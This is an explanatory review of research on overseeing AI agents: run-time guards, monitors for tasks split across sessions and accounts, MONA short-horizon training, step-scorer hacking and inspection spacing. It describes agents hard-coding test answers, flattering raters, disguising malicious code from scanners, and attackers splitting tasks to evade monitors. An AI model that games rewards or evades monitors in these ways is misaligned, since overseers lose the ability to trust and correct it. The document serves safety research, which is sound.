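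The researchers had reason to think that written labels lose information. They compared pairs of trajectories with identical messages and an identical final call. Only the description of the called tool differed, which made the call unsafe in one trajectory of each pair. The scores behind three guards' labels ranked the unsafe trajectory higher no more often than chance, but a simple measurement of the guards' internal states ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. The scores did better on pairs that differed in openly harmful content, ranking over 70% correctly.

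The models' internal signals for harmful content and for unsafe tool use pointed in almost unrelated directions. A guard that has learned to recognise harmful language may therefore have learned little about whether an action fits the user's instructions. For example, a payment to the right company for the right amount is still wrong if the user asked only for a review of the invoice.

In its simplest form, TACIT takes a vector $x$ of internal values from one layer of the model and calculates

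$$P(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(u \cdot x + c),$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and the weights $u$ and the constant $c$ are all that training adjusts. With the smaller of the two models tested, that is 5,121 numbers.

Jiao and Anderson report macro-F1, which weights safe and unsafe trajectories equally, averaged over six benchmarks. TACIT's simplest version scored 80.7 out of 100 and its best 86.2. The best of three openly available guards, an older member of the AgentDoG family, scored 62.3. But TACIT had trained on other examples from the same six benchmarks, while the researchers used the guards as released. When they left each benchmark out of training in turn, TACIT's best version scored 65.7 and the guard 61.1. With the other model, the simplest version scored 58.3, below the guard. Most of TACIT's original lead therefore came from training on the same benchmarks.

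TACIT's clearer advantage is speed. It took 40 milliseconds per trajectory, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard, a guard of similar size that writes out its verdict. This is fast enough to run before every tool call. However, the tests used complete trajectories, so they do not show whether TACIT would raise an alarm before the harm was done. Its benchmarks also mix many kinds of risk, so the scores are only indirect evidence about decomposed tasks.

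### Tasks split across sessions, accounts and agents

All of these defences work only if the relevant calls are in one history. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) points out that most guardrails reset with each session, so if a user spreads the false bookings over several conversations, each reviewer sees only some of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case in which attackers divided their work into small, innocent-seeming tasks and withheld the full context from the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the campaign's methods had spread to every class of actor the company investigated.

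When one user works through several sessions under one account, the service can keep a record between them. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that stores the capabilities a user has gained so far, rather than a summary of past conversations. If $K_n$ is the record after session $n$ and $k_n$ is what that session provided, then

$$K_n = K_{n-1} \cup k_n.$$

Repeated or harmless sessions neither add to the record nor remove anything from it. But because the record never shrinks, a busy professional may gradually collect the same pieces for honest reasons, so the detector needs a good way to judge the pieces in combination.

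If a lead agent divides a task among several other agents, each may receive only a harmless piece. Pramod and colleagues recommend watching the lead agent, whose trajectory contains every request it sends. A developer who runs all the agents can also merge their trajectories into one. If other companies run some of the agents, the developer can't see the work those agents do.

Harm spread over separate accounts is harder to detect, because the service does not know which histories belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the content of requests to try to link them. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score, and the system groups the request with similar ones from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most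 suspicious of them together and decides whether they form one campaign. About 99% of requests never need this last step and have almost no delay.

The researchers hid split-up hacking exercises in simulated traffic and counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 81% to 87% of campaigns while refusing something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at a similar false-positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 66% and the ordinary one 55%, at a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Their monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier.

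These results are a moderate improvement. They also qualify the paper's description of single-conversation monitors as "structurally blind", because those monitors caught at least one request in most campaigns, though one refusal may not end a campaign. The method's advantage narrowed as harmless traffic grew, and a large service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say that their method does not solve the problem.

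Sun and colleagues explain why no method of this kind can solve the problem completely. Suppose five apparently unconnected accounts each ask for an hour of the same colleague's time. The accounts might belong to five people who each need to meet the colleague, or one person might control them all. If the requests, their timing and everything else the service can observe are the same in both cases, any rule based on those observations will make the same decisions in both. A more capable monitor would not help, because its data would not show who controls the accounts.

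Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing each to refuse at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the harmful tasks or exceeded these limits. The researchers conclude that a service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable evidence of who is behind an account, a cost for opening new ones, or control over how people use the answers. Stronger identity checks reduce privacy and shut out some honest users.

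Controlling use may be more practical for agents than for chatbots, because an agent's actions often take effect in a system that somebody runs. For example, a company that operates a calendar can count the hours booked in someone's week and ask that person to confirm any further bookings, no matter how many accounts the requests came from.

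## Harm within a single step, and the choice of step size and horizon

A calendar agent can fill a colleague's week with 30 separate bookings or with one script that makes all 30. A run-time reviewer can see the whole harm at once in the script, which should make it easier to catch. However, training with a short horizon doesn't keep the agent from learning to write such a script. MONA stops later rewards from shaping earlier steps, but here the agent does the damage and receives the reward in the same step.

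### Hacks that fit in one step

The clearest case is in MONA's test-driven development task, where the agent can pass every test without solving the problem by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Even thorough tests contain their own answers, so this hack needs no preparation and MONA does not remove the incentive for it. Lindner told Filan that agents sometimes did this in the experiments, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, though he did not know why.

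The length penalty of 0.002 per character discouraged this hack, because a program with a separate branch for each test is long. Farquhar and colleagues report that the penalty was typically between 0.2 and 1.0, which corresponds to 100 to 500 characters. If each of ten branches takes 40 characters, the penalty for the branches alone is 0.8, so the program scores at most 0.2 even if it passes every test. An honest program of 100 characters that passes only eight of the ten tests scores 0.6.

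The length penalty discourages hard-coding only if the tests differ and a genuine solution is shorter than a hard-coded one. The ordinary agent wrote ten copies of one test, so a program could pass by returning a constant, and the penalty favoured this one-line hard-coding. The MONA agent kept writing varied tests, so hard-coding still required a longer program, which the penalty discouraged. In this task at least, the penalty worked better against the single-step hack when training did not also reward the multi-step one.

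Flattery in a single reply is harder to fix this way than hard-coded answers, which are noticeable from the program's length. A rater who already believes what a flattering reply says may not be able to tell it from an honest one.

The agent can also make any step look more useful than it is. If it persuades the overseer that a useless tool call is valuable, the call keeps its full approval under MONA, because later results don't change the score. Ordinary training would also count the poor result at the end, provided the final score is sound. A short horizon therefore removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, but it also removes one check on single-step hacks.

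### Why one step should be easier to check than ten

The MONA team accepts this trade-off because they expect single-step hacks to be easier to detect and fix. Lindner argued to Filan that an agent has fewer ways to trick its overseer in one step than in ten. An agent choosing among 20 plausible calls at each step has 20 possible single steps but about ten trillion possible ten-step sequences. A long sequence of steps that each look only slightly odd can also lead to a situation the overseer does not understand at all. Lindner expects people to then trust the numerical score more and their own judgement less.

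But ten steps also do more work than one, so a developer with a given job has to choose between many short steps and a few long ones. Doing the job in one step does not obviously make it easier to judge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a series of steps is still harder to evaluate than a single step of similar length, because each action in the series depends on how the environment responded to the one before. They offer this as a hypothesis, and their experiments did not compare the two. They also concede that very long or consequential single steps are very hard to evaluate.

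The argument also concerns attempts to trick the overseer, not harmful aims in general. A step can be easy to understand and still be part of a harmful task, as decomposed tasks show.

### When step scorers reward what only looks right

In large training runs, a model usually has to score the steps, and the agent can learn to earn high scores from it instead of doing good work. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) observed this in *VeriGate* when they trained two language models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, to solve math problems while a process reward model scored each reasoning step. In one version, the reward was the product of the step scores. On a set of hard problems, that reward rose quickly while the share of correct final answers stayed almost flat.

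A step scorer learns from imperfect labels which features tend to accompany good steps. Some of those features, such as a tidy layout, are easier to produce than a correct argument, and training strengthens whatever raises the score. One solution from the experiment had neatly numbered steps and scored high despite a basic error. The hacked solutions also overused certain stock words.

To check whether the high scores meant anything, the researchers had a second step scorer, which played no part in the training, grade the same models:

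| Training method | Scorer used in training | Outside scorer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores as the reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The outside scorer disagreed sharply with the first scorer about the model trained on step scores alone. But both models solved about equally few of these problems, so the claim that VeriGate improved the reasoning here depends on the outside scorer, which the researchers consider the weaker of the two scorers.

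On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the small model answered 31.2% correctly when trained on step scores alone and 71.1% when the only reward was an automatic check of the final answer. The larger model did almost as well with step scores alone (92.0%) as with the final-answer check (92.3%).

VeriGate, the proposed remedy, has three parts:

- **A gate.** The model makes several attempts at each problem. If some succeed and others fail, only the check of the final answer counts. The step scorer takes over when every attempt fails.
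- **Relative scores.** Training compares each step's score with the average for the same problem. A habit that raises every score by the same amount then earns nothing.
- **Credit for what follows.** A step also receives the scores of all later steps in the same solution.

The gate seems to account for much of the improvement, since adding it to the version that multiplied step scores brought the small model back up to 71.0% on GSM8K. Compared with training on final answers alone, the full method raised the average score across six tests from 24.8% to 27.8% for the small model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

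The remedy has weak points even in mathematics. The gate gives the step scorer control on the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found its scores least reliable. Before training, the small model failed every attempt on 82.9% of the problems in the hardest set they examined. Relative scoring cancels the effect of a habit only if the habit affects all the attempts equally. If only one attempt has the flattering layout, it still gains.

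Agents that use tools raise two further problems. The gate depends on a trustworthy final check, but in the calendar task that check is the flawed part. Giving each step credit for later scores also restores the incentive MONA removes, because an early step can again be rewarded for setting up a later one. The researchers list tool use among the areas they have not tested.

Other remedies limit how hard training pursues the score. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting behaviour, but Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance does not measure danger, and that the penalty is hard to set when nobody can detect the hacking. Another proposal, quantilization, aims for a fairly good score instead of the highest one, but it is hard to decide what score is good enough. Lindner did not consider quantilization clearly worse than MONA and wanted to see the two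 compared in practice.

### How large a step should be

According to Farquhar and colleagues, a step must be small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and it should be safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. Many environments have a natural unit for a step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request. Long steps may be safe for a weak agent, but a strongly superhuman agent may need very short ones, and nobody knows how short.

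Lindner told Filan that he would choose the largest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan from which people could not recover, since larger steps leave more room to find good strategies. For example, a developer might stop an agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is sound, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. Lindner would find the limit by analyzing possible threats and testing how well the overseer judges work of different lengths. Better tools for overseers would allow longer steps.

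Combining ten calls into one step has much the same effect as lengthening the horizon to ten, because a single score then credits all ten calls. In the gridworld, the horizon could safely be longer when hacks needed more preparation, and Farquhar and colleagues interpret this result as applying to step size too. But in practice a developer will not know how much preparation the easiest hack needs, and so has to estimate it conservatively.

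Very small steps also cause problems. Every extra step needs a score, and an overseer can hardly judge whether one keystroke helps with a task that will take a day. If people do the scoring, they may tire and stop reading carefully, as they do with approval prompts.

Splitting an action does not always help either, because a command of only a few words can delete a shared database. In such cases, the developer has to restrict what the call can do. Farquhar and colleagues mention preventing a computer-using agent from fully deleting files, or confining an agent that manages a data centre to a safe range of settings. They think such limits work best where developers know which actions are dangerous and the agent has few ways to achieve any given result. An agent that can run arbitrary commands has many ways to achieve the same result.

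### Programs and other agents inside one call

A script counts as one step, however many operations it performs, as long as the agent receives no output until the script finishes. Because the script can check conditions and branch as it runs, a single call can be hard to judge for many of the same reasons as a series of steps.

The calendar task shows how this can defeat a short horizon. MONA keeps the flawed scoring program's point from rewarding the deletion only because the booking is a separate call. If one script deletes the meeting and books the session, the point arrives in the same step. With some invented approval scores, the comparison looks like this:

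| Action | Immediate reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a different hour | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run a script that deletes the meeting and books 2 p.m. | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The overseer clearly prefers the different hour, but the script still scores higher under MONA. The overseer would have to rate the script below −0.1 to reverse this. Theorem 3.1 still holds because it doesn't rule out an incentive to influence the current step's reward, and the current step now contains the whole hack.

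Where one step ends also matters in an example from Farquhar and colleagues, in which an agent trained to make money starts sending malicious code and a basic scanner detects it. If developers penalize the agent for the scanner's alarms in ordinary training, it may learn to disguise the code. Farquhar and colleagues expect a MONA agent not to learn this, because disguising the code would not look more useful to the overseer. That reasoning is sound if the disguise is a separate step. If the agent disguises and sends the code in one step, and the scanner's result counts towards that step's score, the agent is rewarded immediately for avoiding the alarm.

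At run time, a guard that can read and understand a long script has more evidence than it would get from a single command. It still has to predict what the script will do with unseen data. When a call starts an existing program, the guard may see little beyond the program's name and settings.

A single step can cover the most work when an agent delegates to another agent. One short message can start a day's work, all of which counts as one step for the agent that sent it. As in the case Filan raised, the overseer can judge whether the assignment is sensible but may not be able to foresee how the second agent will carry it out.

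A developer who controls both agents can treat each of the second agent's calls as a step with its own score, which makes the steps small again. The developer can't do this if another company runs the second agent. Claude Code's checks on delegated work happen at run time and do not affect what either agent learns.

The MONA experiments do not test these cases. They involve no delegation, and the programs in them are typically a few hundred characters long.

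### What a short horizon costs

MONA gives up plans whose value the overseer cannot see in advance, and AlphaGo's Move 37 is the usual example. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, doubted that the move was a good example. Lee Sedol was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it as a blunder. Commentators found the move unusual but could largely follow it once they saw it.

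Filan thought some of the opening moves that programs have introduced were better examples. They look bad until a player works through perhaps the next ten moves, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An overseer who looked that far ahead might approve them. Lindner agreed that a team of experts debating a move might recognise value that one player would miss, though he still expected MONA to lose some exceptionally good moves. How much is lost therefore depends heavily on how much effort goes into the approval. Lindner thought the expense of that effort would probably outweigh any savings from the simpler training.

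Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless argue that agents trained with MONA could be strongly superhuman, mainly because people can recognise a good plan they could not have produced. Their proof that MONA can improve on an expert relies on a similar distinction. An agent trained by imitation copies the expert's choice, while one trained with MONA picks the action that would work best if the expert took over afterwards. But the proof does not show how much better than the expert the agent could become.

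Lindner thought MONA could go significantly beyond human level and be useful for work such as alignment research, but he did not expect it to match what outcome-based training could reach with a well-specified reward. He said it was very hard to predict how far beyond human level MONA could go, and the MONA experiments did not measure this.

A longer horizon does not always make an agent more capable, so shortening it does not always have a cost. The clearest counterexample is the small decision problem in which looking two steps ahead gives a worse result than looking one step ahead. Lindner described it with roughly these rewards:

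| Path | Rewards in order | Total after one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1, −10, 100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, 10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, which is the best overall. To an agent that looks two steps ahead, the lower path seems better, but one that looks three steps ahead prefers the upper path again. Filan suggested that such reversals would be rare if each reward tended to resemble the one before it. Lindner liked the idea, but said the team had never found assumptions that they were happy with and that supported a general guarantee.

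Flawed rewards probably matter more in practice. In the MONA experiments, a long horizon raised the measured reward and made the agents worse at the intended task. Lindner therefore thought it plausible that a short horizon could improve real performance even in the near term.

### How far apart inspections can be

A distant reward may also provide too little information about an early step to be useful. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculated how quickly this information declines when the only check is whether the finished task passed or failed. The theory covers factory lines as well as AI reasoning.

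Suppose a task has $H$ steps, and a learner wants to know from many completed runs whether step $t$ was good or bad. Each later step blurs the difference, because good and bad versions of step $t$ can lead to the same situation further on. Let $\Delta^2$ measure the difference immediately after step $t$, and let $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the largest share of it that can survive each later step. Then no more than

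$$\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$$

of the difference reaches the outcome. To tell the two versions apart with a total error of at most $\epsilon$, the learner needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

runs, as long as the difference that reaches the outcome is no greater than 1. The number of runs therefore grows exponentially with the distance to the outcome. Turning the formula around gives the critical horizon, which is roughly the furthest distance at which $n$ runs could be enough:

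$$H_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}.$$

With a million runs, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.9$, the critical horizon is about 109 steps. If 70% of the difference survives each step ($\eta = 0.7$), the critical horizon falls to 32. More data helps very little, since doubling the number of runs at $\eta = 0.9$ adds fewer than seven steps.

Making many attempts from the same point does not help much either, because the attempts tend to share mistakes. If the results of any two attempts have a correlation of $\rho$, even an unlimited number of attempts is equivalent to only $1/\rho$ independent ones. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 for a language model on school mathematics problems, so repeated attempts were equivalent to at most about two independent ones.

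An intermediate inspection shortens the distance the information has to travel. If every step blurs the difference equally, even spacing is best, and the number of inspections $m$ must be at least

$$m \ge \left\lceil \frac{H}{H_{\text{crit}}} \right\rceil - 1.$$

For a task with 300 tool calls, this gives two inspections with a horizon of 109 steps and nine with a horizon of 32. If some steps blur the difference more than others, inspections should be closer together around those steps.

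The result depends on several assumptions:

- A suitable summary of the current situation contains everything that matters for what happens next.
- The two versions of the task differ only at step $t$, and every later step works the same way in both.
- Every step blurs the difference at least a little. This may not fit some tool calls. A deleted meeting can still be missing at the end of the task, so the evidence may hardly fade.

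The bound is also only a minimum. Steps beyond the critical horizon need more data than the learner has, but steps within it may also be hard to judge. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay on artificial processes built with known values of $\eta$, but left estimating $\eta$ from data to future work. A developer therefore cannot yet use the formula to choose a spacing for a real agent.

Even a reliable estimate would not give a safe spacing between inspections, because the theory is about learning from many runs which step went wrong, and an agent can do serious harm in a single run. Inspecting every 100th call might be enough for learning, but 99 calls would go unreviewed between inspections. If training credits every step with the result of the next inspection, the distance between inspections also becomes the optimisation horizon, so a hack of the same length is possible. MONA avoids the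 fading signal by scoring every step separately, but those scores depend on the overseer's foresight.

### Whether the 2025 advice still holds

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They thought those agents were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify the likely loss of performance. They also expected developers to find and fix reward hacks before the hacks caused catastrophic harm. Fixing hacks after the fact only works if people can notice the bad behaviour, correct it without breaking the agent, and switch the agent off and replace it, all before serious damage occurs.

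They made an exception for developers who cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and do not trust their monitor to catch them all. They wrote that training against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor cannot detect. They also warned against full-horizon training with any reward that acts as a monitor, unless the developer is willing to accept hidden reasoning.

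By late 2026, low stakes are no longer a convincing reason, because coding agents work on live repositories and shared computing systems. The incidents in Anthropic's log came from misread instructions and overeagerness, not from reward hacking, but they show how much an agent's actions can now affect.

The claim that developers can find and fix hacks has held up better. Thaman prevented most exploits just by tightening the test environment, although prompting did little to stop the agents in *BAITBENCH* from taking planted shortcuts. Both studies counted only the hacks that researchers knew how to recognise, whereas MONA is meant for hacks that nobody recognises. A low measured rate of hacking is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not need MONA.

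It is still unknown how much a short horizon reduces the performance of agents with real tools. For most agents, better monitoring and stricter test environments remain the sensible first step, because developers know much more about their drawbacks and how well they work. More agents are probably exceptions now than in 2025, particularly those that can take irreversible actions on systems people depend on. For such an agent, a short horizon would offer little protection unless the developer first limited what a single call can do.
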